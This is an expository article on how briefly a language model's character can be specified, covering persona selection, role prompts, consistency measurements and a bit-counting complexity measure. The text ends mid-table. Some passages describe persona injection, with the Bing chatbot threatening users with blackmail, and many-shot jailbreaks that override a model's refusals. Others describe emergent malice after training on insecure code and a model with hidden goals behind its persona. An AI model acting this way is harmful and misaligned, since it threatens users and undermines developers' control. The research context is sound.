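# How compactly a language model's character can be specified and re-summoned

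## What a language model's character is and where it comes from

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on these models, and people who use them soon notice that they are courteous, eager to help and unwilling to do certain things. A model's character is the stable pattern of traits, values, manner and choices that it shows across many situations. The pattern can be stable even though behaviour varies with the situation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually with friends and is the same person throughout, because person and situation together predict the behaviour.

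The same model can also produce a pirate, a tax lawyer or Sherlock Holmes when asked. Any character a model can enact is a persona, and the Assistant is the persona a chat model shows by default. A name is sometimes enough to bring out a persona, but sometimes it takes pages of description or further training. This depends on how language models produce text and how developers make them.

### One riddle, two answers

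Anthropic's *Give Claude a role*, an older guide for developers from the company that makes Claude, contains a small demonstration. Claude gets a riddle in which two ducks are in front of a duck, two are behind a duck and one is in the middle, and has to give the number of ducks. It answers five. In another run the riddle follows the sentence "You are a master logic bot designed to answer complex logic problems" and a bare instruction to solve it. Now Claude answers that the wording does not settle the number, which could be anything from three to five. (The traditional answer is three, so the role did not exactly produce a triumph.)

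The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or emojis. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define its one operation as taking a sequence of tokens $w_1 \dots w_n$ and computing a probability for each token that could come next, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$. Software around the model draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The context is all the text the model has at each step: the role, if there is one, then the riddle, then the reply so far. Anthropic's *Glossary* likens it to working memory.

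The weights are the numbers inside the network that turn a context into probabilities. Training sets them, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change them. If the same model gave both duck answers, the difference must come from the added words or from random sampling, and we can't tell which from a single pair of replies.

Developers usually put a role in the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user often never sees. The advice to do this has lasted through several generations of models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, whose sample code calls Claude Opus 5.5, says that "even a single sentence makes a difference." In an example from the older guide, Claude explains why the sky is blue, once as a kindergarten teacher and once as a graduate physics professor. Both explain that gas molecules scatter blue light, but the teacher compares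 the sky to a big colourful painting, while the professor names Rayleigh scattering and goes through the wavelengths. The prompt left a great deal unsaid, including how kindergarten teachers talk, and the model supplied that from its weights.

### Why a text predictor contains characters

Training starts with pretraining, in which a developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, such as books, news, code and forum arguments. The resulting base model continues documents and is not very good at answering questions. Characters emerge in pretraining even though nothing in the procedure specifies them, and Andreas (2022) explained why in *Language Models as Agent Models*. Documents have authors with beliefs and aims, so a model predicts the rest of a document better if it can infer from the opening what sort of author wrote it.

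Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them without labeling the authors. The encyclopedia contradicts itself, but most of the articles the network then wrote did not. Of the network's articles, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. By the fifth token, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for first-type articles, the network wrote first-type propositions 89% of the time.

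That is a toy example, but he found something similar in a version of GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. The prompt describes Pat watching someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. If the prompt says Pat "is a physicist", the model has Pat predict that both will fall at the same rate. If it says Pat has never seen the demonstration before, the model has Pat predict that the ball will land first, then corrects the mistake. The model could produce the right physics in both cases, but changing one clause about Pat changed the belief it gave Pat.

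Shanahan and colleagues also describe chatbots as role-playing, but they distinguish a model from a human actor. An actor settles on a part before going on stage, whereas with a model every character that fits the context so far remains possible, and the range narrows as text accumulates. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object. If the chatbot reveals the object and the software then regenerates that reply, the new reply will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A short specification, such as a one-line role, likewise fits many possible characters, and which of them appears depends on chance and the conversation.

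### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turned these ideas into an account of where the Assistant comes from. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and robots. Post-training, the stage that turns the text predictor into an assistant, then selects one of these characters and refines it. The developer feeds the model dialogues between a user and an Assistant, and adjusts the weights to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely.

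The three Anthropic researchers claim no originality and credit six earlier works, including those of Andreas and of Shanahan and colleagues. Another of the six, *the void*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025), argues that developers began with only a short specification of the Assistant as a helpful AI, and that the models filled in the rest, partly from what people had written about chatbots.

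The formal statement in *The persona selection model* treats training as evidence about who the Assistant is. Write $c$ for a candidate character, $D$ for the post-training examples and $h$ for the context. Taken literally, the statement amounts to Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid D, h) \propto P(c)\,P(D \mid c)\,P(h \mid c)$$

Pretraining supplies $P(c)$, the plausibility of each character before any evidence. Each post-training example raises the probability of characters who would have replied that way and lowers the probability of those who would not. The context updates these probabilities in the same way while the model runs. The result is still a distribution over Assistants, and Marks and colleagues state that it need not be one coherent persona across all contexts. They also think a strictly literal reading of this account is somewhat too strong, since post-training teaches some things that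 no pretraining character could do, such as the syntax for operating Anthropic's software tools.

Their best evidence is that training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. A model trained on examples that use archaic names for birds can start to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and put the number of American states at 38. A model trained to slip security holes into code can start to express a desire to harm people. These results make little sense if training only installs habits, but they do if the model infers what kind of person would write its training examples. A control experiment supports this explanation. When the user's message in the training data asks for insecure code, the same replies no longer produce a malicious model, presumably because doing what one is asked is weak evidence of malice.

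Evidence from inside models also supports the account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits form early in pretraining, and that directions taken from those early stages still shift the finished assistant's behaviour. We would have little reason to expect this if post-training built the Assistant from nothing.

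*Story Imprinting* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the theory. It reports that when models were trained on third-person stories about human characters, with no Assistant in them, the characters' traits could still carry over to the Assistant. This fits the theory, since it suggests that a model uses overlapping machinery for human characters and the Assistant. But many of the traits were arbitrary quirks, such as bringing up bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. No coherent character from pretraining is likely to have that habit, so selection alone cannot explain the result. Further training can apparently add new traits to the character as well as select among old ones.

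### Is there anything behind the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything an AI assistant does. At one extreme, the model is what a popular image calls a shoggoth, an alien creature with goals of its own, and the Assistant is a mask it can take off. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no goals of its own. An intermediate possibility is that the model learns a router in post-training, a simple mechanism that switches between personas. A router trained to keep users engaged could pursue engagement even if no single persona had that goal.

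One of their experiments shows how hard it is to decide. They wrote a user's message that offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task depending on a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the task is to calculate a dice probability, which is among the model's most preferred tasks. If it lands tails, the task is to write a script for poisoning a city's water supply, which is among its least preferred. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants, with different tasks and the sides swapped, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the base model typically stayed near even odds. The result is part of the user's message, so the Assistant's preferences are affecting text that the Assistant does not speak. A shoggoth with preferences of its own would explain that,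 but so would an operating system in which post-training had nudged every character towards the Assistant's tastes.

*On the functional self of LLMs*, an essay proposing a research programme, distinguishes three possibilities. A model might have a settled self that differs from the Assistant, it might have fully become the Assistant, or it might have no self at all, only personas. The last would be a problem for developers, because the Assistant would be one role among many, and it would be hard to stop the model from adopting another on request. Nobody has settled which possibility is correct, so a model could match a specified character on every test while some of its behaviour still came from something the specification didn't cover.

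### Addresses and descriptions

A short text can produce a character either as an address, which points to one the model has already learned, or as a description, which supplies what the model lacks.

The name "Sherlock Holmes" points a model to a character it has already learned. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, another guide for developers, gives an example in which a user is fifty turns into a chat with Claude playing Holmes and asks what he deduces about the owner of a muddy shoe. Claude breaks character and begins its answer "As an AI assistant". If the developer starts the reply with the detective's name in brackets, Claude stays in character, addresses Watson, traces the reddish mud to Hampstead Heath and suspects the owner of practising a martial art. This is an illustration in a manual, not an experiment, and the fifty earlier turns no doubt helped. Still, two words took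 the place of a long character sketch, because Conan Doyle's stories and a century of imitations were in the training data.

A model can't tell who Sela is from her name alone. She is a shopkeeper's daughter in a town that pumped its lake dry, and she comes from one of the stories that *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned into simulated worlds with models playing the characters. The researchers had to supply her traits, way of speaking, relationships and past, her secret knowledge of a woman whose touch brings water, and her goal of restoring the town's supply. Even this description relies on the model's reading. The two words "investigates persistently" are enough only because the model has read about a great many persistent investigators. A description of a new person consists largely of short references to things the model already knows, and it gets long where the person differs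 from anything familiar.

Real specifications often contain both, and Peng and Chen (2026) tried to separate them in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*. They used a Chinese benchmark of 77 fictional characters and replaced each character's name with a placeholder in the prompt, which also contains a profile and some earlier dialogue. A scoring model then rated the replies from 1 to 5. The averages below are for consistency with the character.

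| Model | With the name | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |

Only the drop for GPT-4o was statistically significant. A name seems to add little to a full profile, though the test probably understates how much names convey. The other characters kept their names, and a model that reads about somebody whose friends are Ron and Hermione can guess who he is. Peng and Chen did not test names without profiles, where a name's ability to summon a character would be clearest.

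How short a character's specification can be depends on the model, whether one counts length in tokens or in bits. The name "Sherlock Holmes" specifies the character almost completely, but only for a model that has learned the stories. A character from this year's fiction needs a page of description now, but may need only a name for a later model trained on the book.

The model also fills gaps with its own defaults, which can be hard to see from outside. Zhang and colleagues tested six models as actors at 3,846 decision points in 40 stories. They compared what a character did with what the same model did when they removed the persona and left only the name, location and factual memories. They graded each action on a five-step scale of how hard the character pushes: yielding, holding, pressing, opposing or crossing a line. In three choices out of four, the action without the persona was already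 within the range the persona would accept. The persona demonstrably changed the grade in a direction that suited the character in fewer than one choice in five. A character behaving as specified is therefore weak evidence that the specification caused the behavior, although the scale is coarse and a persona can change a character's words and reasons without changing the grade.

### What developers need to find out

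Persona injection is text from an unintended source, such as a user's message, that makes a model take on another character. Shanahan and colleagues explained in 2023 that this can happen because the developer's description of the character is necessarily brief, and the conversation keeps extending it and can eventually overwrite it. A recent example at the time was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened some users with blackmail and declared its love for others. How much text does it take to displace a character, and does a fuller specification make that harder?

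A model can also slip out of character when nobody is trying to make it, as in the Holmes example with the muddy shoe. So developers need to know how long a specified character lasts, and whether the same few words will bring it back in a new session or in another model.

A character can be written into the context or trained into the weights. If Marks and colleagues are right, both give the model evidence about what the character is like, and enough of one can outweigh the other. That is how they explain many-shot jailbreaks, in which a long run of examples of an Assistant complying with harmful requests gets a model to comply with one it would normally refuse. The open practical question is how many words of context it takes to undo a given amount of training, and how much training it takes to make a character withstand that context.

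## Deciding what counts as the same character, and counting length

We can't say how compactly a character can be specified until we decide how closely the model's version must match the original. The name "Sherlock Holmes" is enough if readers only need to recognise the detective. But even a page of description may not be enough to make the model's Holmes accept and turn down the same cases as Conan Doyle's, for the same reasons.

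To measure how compactly a character can be specified, a researcher first chooses the situations in which to test it, a score for how well the behaviour matches the target, and the threshold for a pass. The researcher then looks for the shortest specification that passes and confirms it on situations not used in the search. The search has to come last because anyone who writes a hundred short prompts before picking the test can nearly always find a test that one of them passes.

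### One persona in five kinds of text

Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, tested how much the choice of situations matters. They gave personas to five models with between 3 and 70 billion weights. Each persona was defined by a mood (happy or sad), one of six occupations, political views, or a combination of the Big Five, the personality traits psychologists use most (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each persona filled in surveys, wrote an 800-word personal story, wrote twenty Facebook updates and answered single questions on topics such as family and music. In a fifth task, another model replied to the persona's answer and the persona responded once more. The surveys have their own scoring keys, and GPT-4o labelled everything else.

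Their score is the entropy of the labels, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{x \in X} P(x)\log P(x)}{\log |X|}$$

Here $X$ is the set of possible labels, such as happy and sad, and $P(x)$ is the share of responses that get label $x$. If every text by a persona reads as happy, $H$ is 0. If nine in ten read as happy and the rest as sad, $H$ is 0.47, and an even split gives 1. A neutral text is given a random label, so neutral texts also raise $H$.

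For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, the average score was 0.07 for happiness when that was the assigned trait, 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics. Surveys, stories and social posts gave more consistent results than chat, and scores from different kinds of task were mostly weakly correlated. In chat, consistency did not differ significantly between assigned traits and those left open.

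Much of this is not really failure, since people talking about their favourite music rarely bring up economic policy. But if a test gives the character no occasion to show itself, a good specification will score the same as none at all, so the test set needs situations in which the target and the default Assistant would act differently. It probably also needs some in which they would act alike, or the search will favour specifications that make the character display its traits even where they don't fit.

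A persona can also be consistent without matching its prompt. One that is supposed to be sad but always comes out happy gets a perfect entropy score. Reusens and colleagues therefore also recorded the direction of each trait, and found that the models mostly followed instructions but had trouble being antagonistic or careless. Where the prompt left a trait open, the models tended to be happy, agreeable and conscientious, or fell back on stereotype. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the economists came out introverted and the other five occupations extraverted.

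### Self-reports and behaviour

The easiest way to score a model's character is to ask the model about itself. In November 2026, Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* reported a study in which psychologists gave seven models personality questionnaires and open questions, ten times each. The models described themselves fairly consistently, and presented themselves as more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable than 70 human participants did. A stable score that is easy to collect is attractive to anyone comparing hundreds of prompts, but it may measure little except how the model answers questionnaires.

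Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared the questionnaire answers of twelve post-trained models with their behaviour in tasks borrowed from psychology. One task measures risk-taking by how many cards the model chooses to turn over when some carry penalties. Another measures sycophancy by how often the model changes its judgement of a moral dilemma after seeing a user's contrary opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

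They then added personas. Prompts made of agreeable adjectives raised self-reported agreeableness so much that questionnaire scores reliably predicted which runs had the persona (regression coefficient 3.95), but sycophancy did not (0.03, p = 0.67). Some wordings of the persona affected sycophancy slightly more, but the effect stayed weak and inconsistent. A persona with strong self-control likewise changed questionnaire scores but barely changed behavior in the card game.

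An obvious objection is that broad traits predict single acts badly in humans too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.2. An agreeable person may well keep her view of a moral dilemma and be nice about it. Much of the same team addressed this in a second study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), by adding questions about the exact behaviour they were going to test, such as whether the model intended to turn cards over carefully in this game. They tested eleven models, sometimes with the questions and the task in the same conversation and sometimes in separate ones. The table gives the average correlation between what the models reported and what they did.

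| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Big Five answers never got above 0.07 on any of these. So part of the earlier gap came from the questionnaire, and specific questions do better. In a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, the link was strong but backwards. Models that reported a firmer intention to sort words without bias produced more stereotyped pairings, with a correlation of −0.59 in one conversation and −0.66 across two.

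The collapse for sycophancy is the most useful result for measuring characters. The models' self-reports correlated fairly well across the two settings (0.59), but their behaviour did not (−0.02). The models acted in line with the questionnaire only when it was still in the context. A questionnaire in the same conversation is therefore part of the specification, because it adds a page of text about the character just before the test. Nobody includes that page when counting the specification's length.

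Kocielnik and colleagues also tried thirty short character descriptions, or personas. These made self-reports steadier from one conversation to the next in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but they did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it. Personas weakened the link in Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, which had both kept it without them. This fits the weak effect of personas on choices in Zhang and colleagues' stories. These results are for short prompts, and longer specifications or training might affect behaviour more. But a search scored by a questionnaire will tend to find a prompt that makes the model describe itself as the character, which is easier than making it behave like the character.

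### Choices and judges

Choices between options look closer to behaviour, but the results depend heavily on which answers are allowed. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of sixteen values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. One ranking came from comparing the values in the abstract, and the other from choosing between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set the values against each other. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both, its two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. Letting it answer "depends" or "equal" in the abstract comparisons, and excluding those answers, raised the correlation to about 0.7. Allowing those answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models, because few decisive choices remained.

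Because the weights were the same throughout, a threshold such as "a rank correlation of 0.6 with the target" means little unless the answer format is also stated. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make the model carry out the task it picks, which brings its choices closer to actual behaviour. They also correct for its tendency to favour options based on their position in the list.

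Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of the sixteen values into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to its ranking and often moved them further away, as it consistently did for the Claude models. A ranked list of values is about as compact as a description of character can be, but it seems to have described these models' characters poorly.

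Open-ended replies need a judge, usually another model. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested such judges in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*. GPT-5.4 rated the right answer above one showing the opposite trait 97% of the time. They then made near misses by mixing up traits, such as by pairing a reply written for an extravert with a profile that calls for agreeableness. With these, the judge rated the right answer above both wrong ones only about 45% of the time.

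That figure makes GPT-5.4 look worse than it is, because the judge rated on a five-point scale and a tie counted as a failure. On a more lenient measure, which counts each comparison separately and a tie as half, GPT-5.4 scores about 79%. In Li and colleagues' own method, the judge answers three narrower questions, about what the reply is trying to do, its stance towards the other person and its style. The score is the average of the probabilities the judge gives to "fits the persona". With this method the much smaller Qwen 2.5 got 68% on the strict measure and 81% on the lenient one. The method clearly helps Qwen, which got 72% on the lenient measure with plain ratings. But Qwen's large lead over GPT-5.4 on the strict measure comes mostly from the method's finer scale, which produces fewer ties.

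The ratings also shifted with the choice of judge, the randomness in the judge's sampling, and the use of a seven-point scale instead of a five-point one, so anyone who sets a threshold has to fix all of these too. Checking a sample by hand is also worthwhile. Reusens and colleagues labelled 100 texts themselves, and their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is decent, but a specification could still pass or fail because of the judge's mistakes.

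### Where to put the threshold

No score comes with a natural pass mark, but two reference points help. One is the score with no specification, $s_{\text{none}}$, since the default Assistant often does what the character would have done anyway, as in those same stories. The other is the score with the fullest source available, $s_{\text{full}}$, which could be the original character on a second run or everything that anyone has written about it. The fidelity of a specification that scores $s$ is then the share of the gap that it closes:

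$$F = \frac{s - s_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{none}}}$$

*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) reports figures of this kind for real people. Gulaya split each of fourteen historical autobiographies in half and had a model distil the first half into a specification of about 7,000 tokens, mostly patterns in how the person reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 then predicted how the person would respond to situations from the second half. Five judge models scored each prediction from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the book. For nine people about whom the model had little prior information, the specification raised the average score by 0.68 and the entire first half raised it by 0.91, which gives an $F$ of 0.75. The source texts averaged 163,000 tokens.

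Gulaya works at Base Layer, a company that builds such specifications. Also, predicting a person is not quite the same as playing one. All nine people started at 2 or below, and even with half an autobiography in the context, the average stayed under 3, the score for getting the right domain but the wrong outcome. Getting three quarters of the way to that average still gives a mediocre likeness, so a report of $F$ should include the raw scores.

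Another control in the same study sets a lower limit for the threshold. Over all fourteen people, the right specification raised the average by 0.35, and a randomly assigned specification of another person raised it by 0.15, more than two fifths as much. Deliberately mismatched specifications lowered it by 0.25. If the threshold is lower than the score from a randomly assigned specification, the test will accept the wrong character.

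### Task complexity

With a score and a threshold, we still need a definition of "shortest" that covers a prompt, a set of examples and a change to the weights alike. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, ICML, 2026) provides one. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and that post-training only brings it to the surface. People had defended this by pointing to how few examples, how few changed weights or how short a prompt a model needs, but nobody could compare the three.

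A task $T$ consists of inputs $x$, drawn from a distribution $p$, and a function $S(x, y)$ that scores an output $y$. A program $P$ has access to the model's weights $\theta$ and produces an output for each input. The complexity of the task at score $d$, given the weights, is the length in bits of the shortest program whose average score reaches $d$:

$$C(T_d \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[S(x, P(x, \theta))] \ge d \,\}$$

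Without the model, the same task has complexity $C(T_d)$, which is presumably enormous for anything that requires knowledge of English. The difference, $C(T_d) - C(T_d \mid \theta)$, is the information the model holds about the task. This formalizes the point that a two-word name works only for a model trained on the stories. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can't measure the difference because nobody knows how to find a short program that solves such tasks without a model.

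Even when the model is given, we can only establish an upper bound on the complexity. If a program reaches the score, the complexity is at most that program's length. To prove that nothing shorter works, we would have to know what every shorter program does, but some of them run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. The definition includes Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, as a special case, and no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. So "the shortest specification" of a character always means the shortest one found so far.

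The length also depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python and count the script and any data it loads, but not the standard libraries. They also don't count the work of finding the program, so a prompt's length is the same whether it took a month of searching or somebody guessed it.

They look for short programs of three kinds.

- A data program contains training examples in compressed form. It unpacks them, trains the model on them and then runs the result.
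- A parameter program contains the numbers of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that alters the model, at 16 bits for each number in the standard version.
- A prompt program contains a compressed prompt, which it unpacks and places before each input.

The model itself compresses the text. Arithmetic coding uses about $-\log_2 q$ bits to store a token to which the model gives probability $q$, so text that the model predicts well takes fewer bits.

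Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following on SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and on the 7-billion and 32-billion versions of Olmo3. Without a program, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion model's score to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion model's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. In a prompt program, the script alone takes up 3,704 bits. If these two were prompt programs, as the shortest ones mostly were, their prompts took up about 650 and 290 bits.

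Prompts performed best at the shortest lengths, data programs at middle lengths, and adapters only when the program could be long. The last few points of performance required a much longer program. The largest model reached 78.4% on the maths problems with a program of about 150 kilobytes, roughly six points more than with 545 bytes.

### Before and after post-training

The same measurements on models at different stages of training show how post-training changes these lengths. Pretraining raised the best achievable maths score for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 from 1.1%, with random weights, to 67.6%. But reaching that score took a program of about 5 million bits, and reaching the best instruction-following score took about 25 million. SmolLM3 reached its best maths score only at 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the model, so the "specification" was in effect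 a new set of weights.

After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the results, and the best scores were higher. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% in maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% in instruction following. Post-training had moved the information into the weights, and a short prompt was now enough to use it. Both models' post-training data included material for these two tests, which may account for part of the drop in useful program length.

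None of these tasks involves reproducing a character, so applying the measure to character is an extension. The definition carries over easily, with the test situations as the inputs, $S$ as the fidelity score and $d$ as the threshold. But while a maths answer is right or wrong, every score for character has the faults described above, and a search for the shortest program is very likely to exploit them. If $S$ is a questionnaire, the result will be the shortest program that gives the right answers to it, which may not reproduce the character in other situations.

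Post-training may also affect characters less uniformly. By definition, the Assistant needs no specification in a post-trained model, and personas close to it should need only a short one. A persona that post-training worked against could need a longer specification than it did before. Reusens and colleagues had trouble with antagonistic and careless personas, which would fit this pattern, but they did not test the same models before post-training, so this remains a guess.

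### Counting the bits

SmolLM3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so picking one takes $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. At that rate, a 200-token description takes 3,400 bits. But most tokens in ordinary prose are easy to guess from the ones before them. If we assume, for illustration, that the model predicts the text at 3 bits a token, the description takes 600 bits. The table gives the same calculations for a two-token name, a specification as long as Gulaya's, and the source text behind it.

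| Specification | Tokens | Bits at 17 a token | Bits at 3 a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 2 | 34 | 6 |
| Description | 200 | 3,400 | 600 |
| Long specification | 7,000 | 119,000 | 21,000 |
| Source text | 163,000 | 2,771,000 | 489,000 |

The 6 bits for the name can't be right, because 6 bits can only pick out one of 64 possibilities and a model has learned far more than 64 characters. A name takes more bits per token than running prose because the text before it doesn't help predict it. If the model gives the name a probability of one in a million, the name takes about 20 bits. Unpredictable descriptions also take more bits, though the effect is smaller. A description of a gruff detective with a drinking problem takes fewer bits than an equally long description of somebody odd, because the model can predict most of it. A token count treats the two descriptions as equal, which is one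 reason to prefer bits.

Measuring length in bits also lets us compare a prompt with training. An adapter with a million parameters, at 16 bits each, takes 16 million bits, about 130 times the 7,000-token specification at the full rate. That comparison should include the fixed length of the script, which is 3,704 bits for a prompt and 8,376 for a standard adapter. When comparing prompts with each other, the script is always the same length, so including it only hides the differences. With the script included, the name takes 3,738 bits and the description 7,104, which makes a hundredfold difference look like a factor of two. For prompts on a single model, it therefore makes sense to leave the script out and report the token count, the compressed size, and the model that did the compressing.

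Whether the long specification is worth 3,500 times as many tokens as the name depends on the character. Gulaya's baseline comes close to testing names alone, because the model got only the question, which presumably made clear whom it was about. Benjamin Franklin, whom Gulaya included for comparison, scored above 3 on that baseline. The nine little-known authors averaged less than 2.7 even with 7,000 tokens each.

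## Finding the shortest description that works

To find a short description, we can start with a name and add text until the character passes its tests, or start with all the available text and cut until it fails. Adding text takes fewer runs and shows how much the model supplies by itself, while cutting shows which lines matter.

### A name or a role word

A name or a single role word describes very little by itself, so everything it conveys must already be in the model's weights. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced what one such word does inside Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with about a billion weights. Their system prompts gave the model student identities that differed in a single token, such as "good", "bad" or "Asian". The model answered 14,024 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge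 in 57 subjects.

On average the word hardly mattered. Students with unflattering labels gave the right answer a probability 0.0027 lower than students with flattering ones, which is a tiny difference, though statistically significant over so many questions. But on some questions one identity got the answer right and another got it wrong, and Poonia and Jain used those for activation patching. They ran the model on both prompts, copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one, and measured what happened to the correct answer's logit $l$, the score that the model turns into a probability. With $P$ for the patched run, $C$ for the failed run and $\bar{l}$ for the average over the four options, the measure is

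$$\Delta_r = [\,l_{\text{correct}}(P) - l_{\text{correct}}(C)\,] - [\,\bar{l}(P) - \bar{l}(C)\,]$$

The largest effects came from the first three MLP layers, which process each token by itself, and from attention layers 9 to 11, which carry information between tokens. In the first MLP layer, copying the output at the identity word alone worked nearly as well as copying it at every position. The early MLP layers affected the answer only through later layers. So the first layers seem to expand the word into a fuller representation, which the middle layers then use. Copying between a "good" and a "sharp" student changed little, as we would expect if the representation holds the word's meaning.

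The experiment traced only questions where the identity changed the answer, so it shows how a word's influence travels but gives little evidence of how strong that influence usually is. It also used exam questions, which leave little room for character.

A role word leaves the character's history, manner and values to the model, and what it fills in may not be neutral. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) tested personas given only the instruction "You are a student". The personas reported a moderate level of ADHD characteristics in themselves, although observers saw only weak signs of them in their writing. One word is enough for someone well represented in the model's training data or for a typical holder of a role, but any other character needs at least a line.

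### One line

A line can assign the character to a group, and the model then supplies the group's traits. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) asked eight models for advice on 600 questions from a web forum about problems between people. In one condition, the model answered in English under a line saying it was a native speaker of, for example, Korean. In the other, the question and answer were both in Korean, and Won and Hu translated the answer into English. They did this for twelve languages.

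The answers from the persona line contained more affiliation words and more positive words than the translated answers. But they were less concrete, focused less on feelings and relationships, and gave less help with planning what to do. Won and Hu also had the models choose a course of action for each problem.

| Condition | Confront | Withdraw | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no persona | 34.1% | 13.9% | 52.0% |
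| English, "native speaker" | 32.3% | 14.3% | 53.4% |
| Answer in the other language | 28.8% | 13.5% | 57.6% |

The persona line lowered the rate of confrontation by 1.8 points, and answering in the native language lowered it by 5.3. Nobody compared either version with real speakers, so the larger shift isn't necessarily more faithful. Still, the persona line made the advice sound warmer than the native-language answers while leaving the models' choices close to those they made with no persona. A line is too short if it changes little besides the tone, or if the character departs from what people expect of the group.

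### A list of traits

Peng and Chen hid the characters' names and added one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types to each profile, along with definitions of the categories. Specifying one of 16 types takes only 4 bits. In one version, the model worked out the type itself by filling in the questionnaire in character, so the type added no outside information about the character.

GPT-4o's score for consistency with the character still rose from 2.80 to 2.98 out of 5. This gain was about twice the drop from removing the name, though it was measured on a smaller set of characters. Types that fans had voted for on a website raised the score less, to 2.88. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained only 0.03 from its own types, and Llama 3.1 405B lost 0.01. Restating what a profile already implies can apparently help some models, perhaps by drawing attention to the character's personality, but it doesn't help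 reliably.

A list of adjectives leaves out how strong each trait is, when it shows, and which one takes precedence when two conflict. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* raises the possibility that mild or partial profiles are the hardest to simulate reliably. The description needs full sentences if the character is only slightly anxious, or is generous to friends and mean to strangers.

### A page

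A description can get longer by using more words for the same attributes or by adding attributes. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested these two changes separately in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*

They first needed a measure of how different a set of personas are from one another. Each persona answered a fixed set of questions about advertising, websites, values and daily life. From the answers they took the activity in the model's final layer and averaged it, which gave one vector $v_i$ for each persona. The distance between two personas is the ordinary straight-line distance between their vectors,

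$$D_{ij} = \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert_2$$

and the score for the whole set is the average over all pairs.

To vary length alone, the researchers wrote six versions of the description with the same core attributes, from a 12-token table to a narrative of about 2,050 tokens. They also used them to predict whether companies' tweets would get high or low engagement.

| Tokens | Distance, Qwen 72B | Distance, Qwen 8B | Correct predictions |
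|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (table) | 9.9 | 5.9 | 58.8% |
| 15 | 14.6 | 7.1 | 63.7% |
| 150 | 14.8 | 7.8 | 60.0% |
| 1,080 | 13.1 | 5.6 | 53.8% |
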